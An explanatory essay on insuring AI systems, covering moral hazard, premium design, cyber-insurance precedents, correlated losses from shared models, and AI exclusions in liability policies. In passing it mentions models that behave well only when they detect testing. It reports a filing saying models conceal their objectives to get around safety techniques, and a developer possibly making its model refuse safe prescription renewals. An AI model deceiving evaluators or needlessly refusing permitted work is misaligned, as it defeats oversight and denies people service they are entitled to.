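Without insurance, the firm is judgment-proof, so it ignores most of the harm it could cause. If its premium depends on how careful it is, the firm pays in advance for the whole risk. If the premium is flat, the firm pays $20 million whether or not it takes the precaution, so it has no financial reason to spend another $5 million on it.

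The premium doesn't have to reflect the firm's care perfectly. Any discount above $5 million would persuade the firm to take the precaution, so the insurer needs to recognise only a little more than half of the reduction in risk.

The flat premium does little damage here because the $1 million saving it removes was already too small to justify the precaution. It would do far more damage at a firm with $3 billion in assets. That firm would take the precaution if it were uninsured, because doing so would save it $10 million, but a flat premium would remove the saving and the firm would stop. Moral hazard is therefore worst at firms that could have paid for their own accidents, which for a $2 billion claim include the largest AI companies.

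Victims would receive the full $2 billion under either policy. A patient who hears that a developer is fully insured can therefore expect compensation. To infer that the developer has been careful, the patient would also need to know how the insurer sets the premium.

### What insurers can do about it

An insurer that charges a flat premium benefits if the firm takes the precaution. It expects to pay out $10 million less, so it would gain even if it paid the $5 million itself. In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Baker and Swedloff identify seven kinds of activity through which liability insurers influence risk, from pricing to dealing with public regulators. Some of these activities would suit AI much better than others.

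A *deductible* is the part of each loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything. It works well for small, frequent mistakes. If a shop's chatbot misquotes prices and each error costs $200, a deductible of $500 per claim leaves the shop paying for every error. A deductible does little to prevent the $2 billion accident. The precaution lowers the risk by half a percentage point, so the deductible would have to reach $1 billion for the precaution to save the firm $5 million on average, and the firm has only $200 million.

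According to Trout, the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that a deductible is just an absence of insurance. Trout replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour by more than its size suggests. That may be right for everyday losses, but for a rare disaster, a deductible can at most restore the stake the firm had before it bought the policy.

Premiums that reward care are more promising, provided the insurer can observe the care. Car insurers often take 20% off the premium for owners who install Lojack, a transmitter that helps recover stolen cars, according to a Cato Institute article on insurers as regulators. Insurers can easily check whether a car has one. They can also raise a policyholder's premium after claims, a practice called *experience rating*. The article cites evidence that experience rating has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms.

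However, an insurer that uses experience rating needs accidents to learn from. Over ten years, the firm in the example has a 90% chance of no accident without the precaution and a 95% chance with it. A clean record is therefore almost no evidence of whether the firm took the precaution, so an insurer that relied on claims would charge nearly the same premium either way.

The insurer may therefore have to inspect. Pollution insurers send engineers to see how a landfill is built and how its operator disposes of waste. Some car insurers monitor driving electronically. Trout cites a study of American drivers who accepted monitoring in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer. Driving involves many small decisions that no rule settles, and these drivers seem to have made them better, so the study is good evidence that an insurer can improve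 judgment as well as equipment. The drivers had volunteered, however, and monitoring might work less well on those who would rather avoid it.

An insurer can also make a precaution a condition of cover. Many cyber insurers require multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity besides a password. Trout suggests that AI insurers could require protection against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. With such a condition, the insurer doesn't have to calculate the right discount, but somebody still has to check whether the firm complies.

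Insurers often save money by accepting what applicants tell them and investigating only if a policyholder later makes a claim. If they find an important lie, they can cancel the policy and refuse to pay. This threat gives firms a reason to tell the truth, and it costs insurers much less than inspecting every applicant. But cancellation could be terrible for victims. If the firm in the example had lied about its precaution and the insurer cancelled the policy, people with $2 billion of losses would have only $200 million to share.

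An insurer's refusal to sell a policy is a stronger threat, as it was for the Texas oil producers that could not find a surety. The threat works only on firms that need insurance because the law or their customers require it. Trout and colleagues describe smaller AI vendors that buy insurance to win business contracts and have to adopt the insurer's safeguards to get it. A developer as large as Google can find customers without an insurer's approval.

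Insurers sometimes pay for research into new precautions. American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and it became known for crash-testing new cars. No single driver would fund a study of headlights, but an insurer with millions of customers gains if they crash less often. Its rivals gain too, and they can charge less because they don't have to recover the cost of the research. Abraham and Schwarcz think this discourages insurers from investing in safety, and the car insurers avoided the problem largely by sharing the cost.

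Insurers also lobby for safety rules, most famously for airbags, but their long-term interest in safety is less clear. An insurer gains if risk falls just after it sells a policy, but could lose if risk falls for good, because premiums would fall too. If it keeps 10% of premiums as profit, it would earn $2 million on a $20 million premium and $1 million on a $10 million one. *The Dark Side of Insurance* (Avraham and Porat, 2023) argues that insurers have incentives to collaborate to keep risks high, including by lobbying. The airbag campaign is some evidence against this, and lower premiums can also attract new customers, but developers' insurers may not always favour the safest technology.

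### Can insurers act as regulators?

In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments. An insurer collects data from thousands of claims and loses money if it misjudges a risk, whereas a government agency inspects only a small sample of what firms do and doesn't pay for the harm it fails to prevent.

They also prefer price incentives to mandates. Suppose a precaution would prevent $10 million in harm and would cost one developer $5 million and another, with an older system, $15 million. A regulator that required it would make the second developer spend $5 million more than the precaution was worth. If an insurer instead offered both developers a $10 million discount for taking the precaution, only the first would take it.

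Insurers also turn vague legal standards into specific instructions. Negligence law requires reasonable care, while a product liability insurer may review a manufacturer's designs, quality controls and warnings, and explain what to change. This helps a firm that doesn't know what a court will expect, but it is less useful for a model's discretion, because insurers prefer things they can check. An insurer can confirm that a building has sprinklers more easily than it can confirm that a model will correctly identify when a patient's tiredness is serious.

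Ben-Shahar and Logue accept that insurers' incentives won't always match society's. Abraham and Schwarcz, whose 2022 critique Trout answers, doubt that insurers do much more than limit a problem insurance created. For example, the $3 billion firm's insurer might inspect it, adjust its premium and persuade it to take the precaution. The insurer could then report that it had halved the risk, but the firm would have taken the same precaution without insurance.

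Some insurers hardly try to reduce harm. Trout cites research finding that insurers that cover company directors often do little to prevent corporate misconduct, and that insurers that cover employment disputes coach employers mainly on how to avoid lawsuits. Courts can also hold an insurer liable for serious safety work it does on a policyholder's behalf, which gives it a reason to avoid that work.

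Trout models when insurers' efforts outweigh the moral hazard. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the AI insurance start-up that Dattani and Kvist founded, so he has a stake in the result. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the study. Trout says that he completed the research before joining the company and that the company did not fund it.

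The model starts from the care a firm would take if it were rational, well informed and able to pay for all the harm it caused. Real firms usually take less. Insurance reduces care through moral hazard and increases it through the insurer's efforts, and it reduces harm overall if the increase is larger. An insurer can therefore improve safety only where the firm's incentives were already flawed.

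The firm with $200 million should value the precaution at $10 million but values it at only $1 million. Good insurance could add the missing $9 million to its incentive, while bad insurance could remove only the $1 million. The $3 billion firm already values the precaution at the full $10 million, so insurance can't improve its incentive and could eliminate that incentive.

Trout thinks insurers can correct other problems besides lack of money: developers are racing for market share, their safety research helps rivals who didn't pay for it, and their founders may be overconfident. Suppose the $3 billion firm believes its yearly risk is 0.1% when it is really 1%. It thinks halving the risk would save it $1 million, so it skips a precaution that would do so. An insurer that knew the true risk would offer a $10 million discount, and the firm would take the precaution even if it still thought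 the insurer was wrong.

This is a good argument for insuring even rich developers, but it requires the insurer to judge the risk better than the company that built the model. Trout argues that insurers are naturally more cautious and have long experience of rare disasters. But he admits that developers have most of the technical knowledge, and an insurer that knows less than its customer could easily set the premium too high or too low.

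The model predicts that insurance will help most with large accidents that hurt strangers, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Customers hurt by a bad product can stop buying it, which gives the seller a reason to be careful even without liability, but strangers can't put that pressure on the seller. Studies of pollution insurance fit the prediction about size. Insurance seems to have reduced harm from large accidents such as oil spills and storage tank leaks, but for small, frequent pollution it sometimes seems to have had only a weak benefit or made firms less careful.

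The type of insurer also matters. Trout finds that most of the best-known successes involve *mutuals*, which are insurers owned by their policyholders. If five AI developers owned a mutual, each would help pay for accidents at the other four, so each would have a good reason to ask what the others were doing. Specialist insurers also do well, and Trout says even sceptics such as Abraham and Schwarcz accept this.

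An insurer that covers a whole industry might still prefer low standards under negligence law, because courts often judge reasonable care by what other firms do. If every developer runs a weak safety test, none looks careless, so an insurer that funded a better test for one customer could make all its other customers easier to sue. Trout sees this as a reason to combine insurance with strict liability.

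Trout doesn't estimate the size of any of these effects. His model is useful for deciding where insurance might help, but it can't show that AI insurers would do enough to offset the moral hazard they cause. The closest evidence on that question comes from an industry that has already tried to insure complicated software.

### The cyber insurance experiment

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to expand the market for cyber insurance. According to Schwarcz and Wolff's *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), people hoped insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and give discounts to companies that used them. They also thought insurers could update their policies every year, much faster than a government could pass a regulation.

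The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to make computer systems more secure. One reason was that insurers lacked data. California had required companies to report breaches of personal information since the early 2000s, so insurers had some data on those. But companies rarely had to report ransomware (an attack that locks a victim's files until someone pays), and they had good reasons to keep it quiet. In 2019 and 2020, ransomware claims rose so unexpectedly that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

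Insurers also found it hard to tell careful companies from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires, which asked, for instance, whether a company used encryption or multi-factor authentication. A company could truthfully answer yes even if it had set up the encryption badly or left some old accounts unprotected. More thorough checks were available, but Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers feared losing customers to rivals who asked fewer questions.

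So most insurers set premiums mainly by a company's revenue and industry. This is close to the flat premium in the example. A company that spent $5 million on better security would pay about the same premium as before, and its insurer would receive much of the benefit.

The insurers' lawyers made it harder to learn from incidents. In the United States, a company can often keep communications with its lawyers out of court. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, attribute lawyers' dominant role after a cyberattack partly to the belief that they can keep the investigation confidential. Some lawyers didn't want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place, in case breach victims used the record to sue. The insurer then couldn't find out which safeguards worked, even from its own claims.

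The same habit could do even more damage in AI. Suppose three patients with blood clots get advice to wait from a clinic's model, and the clinic's lawyers advise staff not to write anything down. The clinic may be harder to sue, but the developer never gets the examples it needs to train the model to recognise such clots.

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) defends cyber insurers. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from large cloud companies, and have agreed on some controls that every customer should have. They also make money. In 2017, the year of the major NotPetya and WannaCry attacks, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of what they collected in premiums. That figure makes their results look slightly better than they should, because some of NotPetya's largest victims, including the drug company Merck,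 claimed on property policies instead.

Insurers' profits don't answer the main criticism, because an insurer can charge 100 companies the right amount in total while giving none of them a reason to be careful. Trout accepts this, but argues that crude premiums can still slow a reckless industry. If an insurer charges a developer $2 million for every million users, the developer will add another million only if they are worth more than $2 million to it.

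This would help, but only to a limited extent, because it discourages the use of safe and dangerous models equally. Revenue is an even worse measure of risk than the number of users. A free chatbot that gives reckless medical advice to millions may earn less than one that sells careful, expensive advice to a few hospitals, so its developer might pay a lower premium.

### Building the checks first

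AI insurers could try to avoid these mistakes by getting better information before the market grows. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers' most fundamental problem is that they can't see which models their customers use, how they govern them, or whether the safeguards they describe exist. It says that fixing this would make the industry's other problems easier to solve. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never built a proper system for verifying such information.

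Governments could help by requiring companies to report incidents. The United States passed a law in 2022 to collect reports of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, two decades after California's data breach law. Schwarcz and Wolff think American cybersecurity would be better understood today if the government had started collecting reports sooner. Trout also supports reporting rules for AI, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much insurers could achieve once those rules are in place.

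AI is much cheaper to test than most risky technologies. An insurer can easily give a model 30,000 test cases, whereas nobody could run enough trials of a nuclear plant to measure how often it melts down. A model that makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 cases would have only about a 5% chance of passing all 30,000. An insurer could base its premium on such tests years before it had enough claims to learn from.

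The tests would have to resemble the cases the model handles in practice, and the result would apply only to the version the insurer tested. They would also miss a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. An insurer could reduce these problems by testing often and checking real decisions. That would cost much more than a questionnaire, so insurers competing for customers might need a common standard before any of them would require such checks.

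Nuclear insurers provide an example of more demanding checks. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts each plant's premium according to what its inspectors find. Insurers had very little data, but by the 1970s they estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of running a reactor, which according to Trout turned out to be roughly right. A government report estimated once in 20,000 years. For 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate means an incident every four years, while the government's means one every 200.

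Critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants have since fallen more than tenfold. Trout gives insurers much of the credit. They surely helped, but the government was also inspecting the plants, and the industry had its own reasons to prevent another Three Mile Island. The figures don't show how many incidents there would have been without insurers.

Insurers would also find AI harder to inspect than nuclear power. A reactor runs for decades and changes slowly, so an engineer who knows it well this year will still know it next year, but an AI developer may replace its model several times between annual inspections. Nuclear insurance is still an encouraging example, because it shows that an insurer can price the risk of a rare disaster before one happens if it is willing to pay for expertise.

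### Insurance without liability

Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, object to the idea that insurance alone could make AI companies bear the cost of the harm they cause. If courts don't hold developers liable, developers have no reason to buy liability insurance. A law requiring them to buy it wouldn't help much, because an insurer that expects no successful claims has little reason to care about the risk.

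Suppose the $200 million firm buys full cover from an insurer that knows exactly how careful the firm is, but victims can recover only a tenth of their losses in court. The insurer now expects to pay $2 million a year without the precaution and $1 million with it. The firm's premium discount for taking the precaution falls from $10 million to $1 million. Because the precaution costs $5 million, the firm skips it, even though the insurer has priced its own risk accurately.

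When the developer avoids the losses, someone else bears them. An injured patient's hospital bill may go to a health insurer, which also wants the patient to avoid bad advice. But health insurers rarely know which products their customers use, let alone charge more to people who use the dangerous ones. Ben-Shahar and Logue make this point about ordinary consumer goods, and it applies equally to chatbots. A developer's insurer can examine one model that advises a million people, whereas a health insurer would have to ask a million people which model they use.

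Even when developers are liable, insurers want to reduce successful claims, which isn't always the same as reducing harm. An insurer will choose $1 million of legal work over a $5 million precaution if both would save it the same amount. Trout considers this the worst way for insurance to fail. He recommends clear rules about who pays, and strict liability for catastrophic harms, because they leave less for lawyers to argue about.

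Workers' compensation is an encouraging precedent. In the 1910s, American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries regardless of fault and required them to have insurance. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945, according to Trout. Better machinery must explain some of that fall. But an insurer had little to gain from arguing that the employer had been careful, so it had more reason to prevent the injury.

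### When deployers stop checking

Moral hazard can also affect the businesses that use a model. A clinic that expects someone else to pay for the model's mistakes has less reason to supervise it. Copyright indemnities from companies such as Microsoft and Adobe probably already have a small effect of this kind, since the customers they cover have less reason to check whether the AI has copied something.

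Suppose a clinic can pay a nurse $100,000 a year to review a model's doubtful answers, which would prevent $300,000 of harm, and the developer can spend $210,000 on retraining that would prevent a different $300,000. Both precautions are worth their cost. If the developer promises to pay for all the harm, it will retrain the model, but the clinic will save nothing by employing the nurse. If the clinic pays for all the harm, it will keep the nurse, but the developer won't retrain the model.

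Splitting the cost of the harm between the clinic and the developer doesn't solve this. The clinic has enough reason to pay for the nurse only if it bears at least a third of the cost, and the developer will retrain the model only if it bears at least 70%. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so every split leaves at least one of them without enough reason to act.

The developer could instead promise to pay for everything as long as the clinic employs the nurse. The clinic would then lose its protection if it let the nurse go, and the developer would still pay for mistakes that retraining could prevent. An insurer could write the same condition into the clinic's policy.

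This works only if someone can tell whether the clinic is supervising the model properly. The developer's insurer may know a lot about the model and very little about the clinic, while the clinic's insurer may not know which model the clinic uses. Either insurer could ask for proof that the clinic employs a nurse, but would find it much harder to learn whether the nurse reads each answer carefully or, after months of seeing the model get things right, has started approving them all.

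## Whether insurers can price and cover AI risk

An insurer can cover a clinic without knowing how carefully its nurse checks an AI model's answers, if it can estimate the average cost of claims from similar clinics. In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a new kind of risk. The industry still uses them, and the Geneva Association (2025), its international think tank, applied them to generative AI.

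| Criterion | What an insurer wants | The difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Without systematic testing, a chance error looks like a built-in fault |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case it could survive | One failure can disrupt many firms at once |
| Average loss | A moderate typical claim | Fines and damaged reputations can make incidents very expensive |
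| Loss frequency | Enough losses to learn from | There is little history so far |
| Information asymmetry | To know nearly as much as the customer does | Insurers struggle to check how firms manage their models |
| Adequate premiums | A price that covers losses and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises the price, which hurts small firms most |
| Acceptable limits | Enough cover to be worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
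| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Some policies might pay for harmful or biased content |
| Legal permissibility | Cover that fits settled law | Copyright and liability law are still changing |

The association concluded that generative AI fails three of these tests under traditional insurance: maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. CSIS mistakenly lists loss frequency instead of average loss in its key judgments, though the body of the paper lists the right three. The difference matters because a shortage of losses would end as more firms used AI, and the Geneva Association's full report expects enough losses in the medium term. Information asymmetry is different because time alone won't show insurers what customers are doing with their models.

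The association calls its verdict subjective, and generative AI is a very broad category. It considers older AI systems relatively insurable because they do one narrow task within set limits. Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine says in the association's report that people can ask a general-purpose model almost anything, even inside a specialised product, so an insurer can hardly anticipate every incident. A model is therefore probably harder to insure the more discretion a firm gives it. A system that only checks whether a renewal request matches an existing prescription should be easier to cover than one that decides whether a patient's tiredness is serious.

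### Why a model's judgment is hard to price

An insurer has to estimate how often a loss will happen and how much it will cost. CSIS uses four cases to show how widely the costs vary. Air Canada lost C$812 over its chatbot, the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to a deepfake of its executives, Google faces a $110 million defamation claim over its AI search summaries, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a copyright settlement.

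CSIS attributes all four cases to systems that confidently generate false content, but at least two have other causes. Criminals made the Arup deepfake on purpose, and Anthropic settled with authors over how it had obtained their books. The Google figure is an amount claimed, not paid. That leaves C$812 as the only payment on the list for a model's own mistake, so the list shows how thin the data are better than it supports the comparison CSIS intended.

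The data also go out of date. Suppose a model causes ten claims a month among an insurer's customers. After ten months the insurer has 100 claims, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. If the developer replaces the model after four months, the insurer has only 40 claims, a margin of error above 30%, and an estimate for a model its customers no longer use. The old claims are still useful because the new version probably resembles the old one. The new version may well be better, but it can improve on most questions and get worse on a few, and those few may be the ones that lead to claims.

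Many insurers don't know which of their customers use AI. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in mid-2025. According to CSIS, it concluded that most of their answers were based on opinion rather than data. Underwriters collected little information about AI use when they sold policies.

The firms keenest to buy cover may also be the riskiest. When the Geneva Association surveyed 600 businesses in six countries, those that had already suffered severe failures of generative AI were more interested in insurance. Suppose 50 careful clinics each cause $10,000 of losses a year on average, and 50 careless ones each cause $50,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge each clinic at least $30,000 to cover its losses. If the careful clinics find that too expensive and leave, the insurer has to charge the rest at least $50,000. Economists call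 this *adverse selection*. Insurance is then poor evidence of care, because the careful clinics are the ones without it.

### A thousand clinics with one model

Insurance normally works because losses at different firms are largely independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 1% annual chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and the chance of more than 20 is under 0.2%. With $20 million available, it can pay every claim in almost any year.

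Now suppose all 1,000 clinics use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty update causes a $1 million loss at every one of them. The average loss is still $10 million a year. But in 99 years out of 100 the insurer receives no claims, and in the other it receives 1,000, totaling $1 billion. An insurer with $20 million could pay 2% of that.

The insurer could hold $1 billion instead, but investors want a return for putting that money at risk. At 5% a year, holding $20 million costs $1,000 per clinic, while holding $1 billion costs $50,000. With each clinic's average loss of $10,000 included, the premium rises from $11,000 to $60,000, even though no clinic is more likely to suffer a loss.

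Insuring another 1,000 clinics that use the same model would double the claims in the worst year to $2 billion. If the original 1,000 clinics were instead split equally among ten unrelated models, each with its own 1% chance of a faulty update, $200 million would cover the claims in more than 99.9% of years. The insurer would have to know which model each clinic used and have ten suitable models to choose from. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) describes insurers' unmodelled risk as concentrated around a small number of developers.

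Faults in shared software have already disrupted many businesses at once. CSIS cites the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a security company's faulty update crashed computers at businesses around the world. A shared fault can also multiply claims within one firm. *Arising Out of AI* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line, which could pass an entire defective batch before anyone noticed, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one.

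Insurers can sometimes predict losses well even when their customers share a model. If a model gives harmful advice once in 100,000 conversations, and an insurer's customers hold ten million conversations a year, the insurer can expect about 100 claims and will rarely see fewer than 80 or more than 120. The large number of conversations makes the total predictable. Pooling doesn't protect insurers when the error rate changes. An update that tripled the rate would raise this insurer's claims to about 300, and claims would also triple that year for every other insurer whose customers use the model. Everyday mistakes of judgment may therefore be quite insurable, as long as the developer doesn't change the model much.

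### Silent cover, and the exclusions that end it

Most insurance for AI losses today probably comes from policies that don't mention AI, which is called silent cover. A business's general liability policy, for example, might cover injuries to customers without specifying whether a person or a chatbot caused them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company with co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI, insurers and universities, found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The company sells AI insurance, so it benefits if conventional insurers become nervous about this exposure. But its main point, that the exposure is "largely unpriced" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic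 AI Risks*), fits what the London underwriters said about how little they ask.

Firms seem to be counting on silent cover, which comes from policies written without AI in mind. More than 60% of the medium and large firms in the Geneva Association's survey believed that they already had insurance for generative AI. Some of them are probably right, and such a policy may well compensate an injured customer in full. But an insurer that hasn't noticed the AI charges the same premium whether a firm uses an excellent model, a terrible one or none. Silent cover therefore gives firms no reason to choose a better model, and gives their customers no evidence that they have done so.

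Insurers have begun to replace silence with exclusions. Most American general liability insurers build their policies on standard forms from a unit of the data company Verisk, which introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's own description of the three forms:

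- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes libel) arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers a firm's products and finished work.

CG 40 47 is worded broadly. According to Lyons, it defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including code. An AI agent built on a language model would almost certainly fit this definition, even if it hurt someone by unlocking a door rather than by writing anything. It is less clear how large a part the AI must play in the injury. If a restaurant's chatbot tells a customer with a nut allergy that a dish is safe, the injury clearly arises out of generative AI. If a chef asks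 a chatbot for a recipe, changes it and then forgets to mention the nuts, the restaurant and its insurer could argue for years over whether the injury did. The insurer W. R. Berkley has proposed an exclusion, which CSIS quotes, that would leave less room for argument. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a claim could lose its cover merely because the injured person's lawyer alleged that AI was used.

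State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses from corporate policies, and more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. Approval doesn't oblige an insurer to use an exclusion. AIG, for example, obtained approval for one but has no current plans to use it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that the rise in filings probably means insurers will soon adopt the exclusions.

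Insurers can also narrow cover in less visible ways. Fenwick, a law firm, warns that at 2026 renewals they may do so through new definitions, revised standard forms or extra application questions. The questions may be a good sign, since an insurer that asks which model a clinic uses has started to deal with its own worst problem. But they also make it easier for the clinic to lose its cover if it answers one incorrectly.

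CSIS overstates how far insurers have retreated from AI risk. It counts the cells in a grid from the Geneva Association's report, adapted from 2023 work by the insurance broker Aon, that sets 14 kinds of AI loss against eight kinds of policy. The grid marks 90 of the 112 cells as excluded. But a firm needs only one policy to cover each kind of loss, and many of those cells would be excluded for any technology. For example, nobody would expect an employment policy to pay for a patent dispute, whether or not AI was involved.

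The exclusions would still change who has a stake in a model's decisions. Suppose a clinic with $500,000 in assets relies on a model that does $2 million of harm to a patient. Under silent cover, the patient can receive the full $2 million, and the clinic loses little. Under an exclusion, the clinic could lose everything it owns, and the patient would receive at most $500,000 from the clinic. That risk should make the clinic choose and supervise its model more carefully. A policy that explicitly covered the AI could both compensate the patient in full and give the clinic a reason to be careful, if the insurer charged less for a better model.

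### Policies that name AI

A few insurers sell explicit cover for AI risk. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, offers a product called aiSure to both developers and deployers. According to the Geneva Association, Munich Re's experts first examine the model, and the price depends on its error rate. One version compensates the customer for its own financial losses when the model fails by an agreed measure, even if nobody sues. Eling, Jia and Wang, in *Insights*, call this kind of trigger *parametric*. It works like an earthquake policy that pays out when a quake exceeds a set magnitude, so nobody has to prove negligence or argue about the cause.

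Armilla, an agency that sells policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London, covers legal costs and damages when a model underperforms, for instance by inventing facts. PICC, a Chinese insurer, is testing a narrower policy. It pays only if AI-generated content infringes someone's copyright or portrait rights or damages their reputation, and that person has made a formal claim to a court, arbitrator or other authority. CSIS reports that CFC, a conventional insurer, wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines in June 2026. It also reports that underwriters at Beazley, another conventional insurer, ask structured questions about how a customer governs its AI before they will cover it.

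The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company both certifies and insures AI agents. This combination could be useful because a certifier that bears part of the losses would lose money by being too lenient, whereas an ordinary auditor keeps its fee even if a product it approved later fails. Testudo, a newer entrant, compiles data on lawsuits. By its count, the cumulative number of American lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. According to S&P Global, its chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, has presented early entry as an advantage at a time when larger insurers were asking regulators for exclusions. Lawsuit data is a sensible basis for predicting future lawsuits, but it leaves out most of the people whom an overcautious model turns away.

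CSIS puts the highest limits on these policies at $25–50 million per customer. That would be plenty for a clinic whose model harmed even ten patients, but it would matter little to a leading developer. Some of the policies also have gaps where deployers might most need cover. The insurer AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber policies, but the Geneva Association notes that the addition mainly serves firms that build their own models and may not apply to a firm that uses ChatGPT.

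None of these insurers appears to price the quality of a model's judgment as such. Munich Re comes closest, because for some tasks an error rate is a good measure of judgment. For example, a lender might use a model to predict which borrowers will repay. No rule can give the answer in advance, but the lender eventually finds out who repaid, and a model that was right about 98% of 10,000 borrowers judged them well. According to CSIS, Munich Re has evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool and already insures its performance.

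Unlike liability insurance, performance cover doesn't depend on a lawsuit, so the insurer and the customer can agree to count needless refusals as errors. A developer that made its model refuse safe prescription renewals more often to avoid being sued would then look worse to its insurer.

A model's error rate may not reveal bad judgment. Suppose two models each make 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. The first model's mistakes cost $100 each, or $2,000 in total. The second makes 19 mistakes that cost $100 each and one that costs $500,000, so its mistakes cost users about 250 times as much. An insurer can weight mistakes by their cost, but its tests may miss the rare, expensive ones.

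The insurer also has to choose the test cases, and discretion matters most in cases that nobody thought to include. The insurer can cover those cases too, but it is mostly guessing at the risk, so a cautious insurer will either charge a high premium or keep its limit low. The market currently offers low limits.

### What the developers carry

OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report cited by CSIS. Semafor notes that accounts of the figure conflict. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, which arranged the cover, said that insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover companies that provide AI models. He said elsewhere that insurers could not afford one provider's mistake causing 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

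Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The settlement is the largest known payment by an AI developer. Authors had accused the company of pirating about half a million books, so it paid roughly $3,000 a book. The settlement is good evidence that a developer can lose a lot of money, but it is little help in pricing the risk of a model's judgment, because people at Anthropic decided how to obtain the books.

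Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the company's accounts that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, enough to pay the settlement 87 times. Much of that money already has a use, because Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Even so, an insurance policy the size of OpenAI's would add only about 0.2% to what Anthropic could pay. Anyone who trusts a leading developer's model because of the money behind it is relying almost entirely on the developer's own money.

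OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurer that the developer would own. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks. CSIS dismisses a captive as "a balance sheet partition", which is fair in that a captive adds no money. If OpenAI moved $1 billion into a captive and then had to pay $3 billion in damages, its owners would lose $3 billion, the same as without the captive.

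Using a captive, an insurer the developer owns, is partly good for those who want the developer to be careful. A captive creates no moral hazard unless it buys reinsurance, because the developer still bears the loss. Money that a captive must keep for claims is also harder to spend on chips, so victims could be better off if the developer ran into financial trouble. But a captive provides no outside opinion of the risk, and if the developer is overconfident about its model, the captive probably will be too.

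Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. In it, the company warned that no single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company also thinks insurers may lack the expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

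Companies use this part of a prospectus to list everything that could go wrong, partly so that shareholders can't say later that they weren't warned. The statement is therefore not a forecast. But Anthropic had no commercial reason to exaggerate how hard the company is to insure, and its view matches Kalinich's.

Another warning in the filing may matter more for pricing. According to Nolan, Anthropic wrote that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". An insurer that sets its premium by testing a model would have the same difficulty, with less access to the model and fewer experts.

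### What a premium or a refusal tells a user

Insurers rarely publish what a clinic pays to insure its AI, and the figure could easily mislead patients who used it to choose between clinics. In a hypothetical example, one clinic uses a model that 1,000 clinics share. Its premium is $60,000, but only $10,000 of that is for its own expected loss, and the rest is there because the shared model could cause losses at many clinics at once. A second clinic uses an obscure model that is twice as likely to cause a loss. Its expected loss is $20,000, but an insurer can pool it with thousands of unrelated risks, so its premium might be $22,000, just over a third of what the clinic with the safer model pays.

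Premiums also depend on how many patients a clinic sees and how much local courts award, so a patient would learn more from the insurer's estimate of harm per 1,000 decisions, excluding the cost of holding capital, than from the premium. Munich Re must calculate a similar figure to set a price. If insurers published these estimates, users could compare models using figures from companies that lose money when they underestimate harm.

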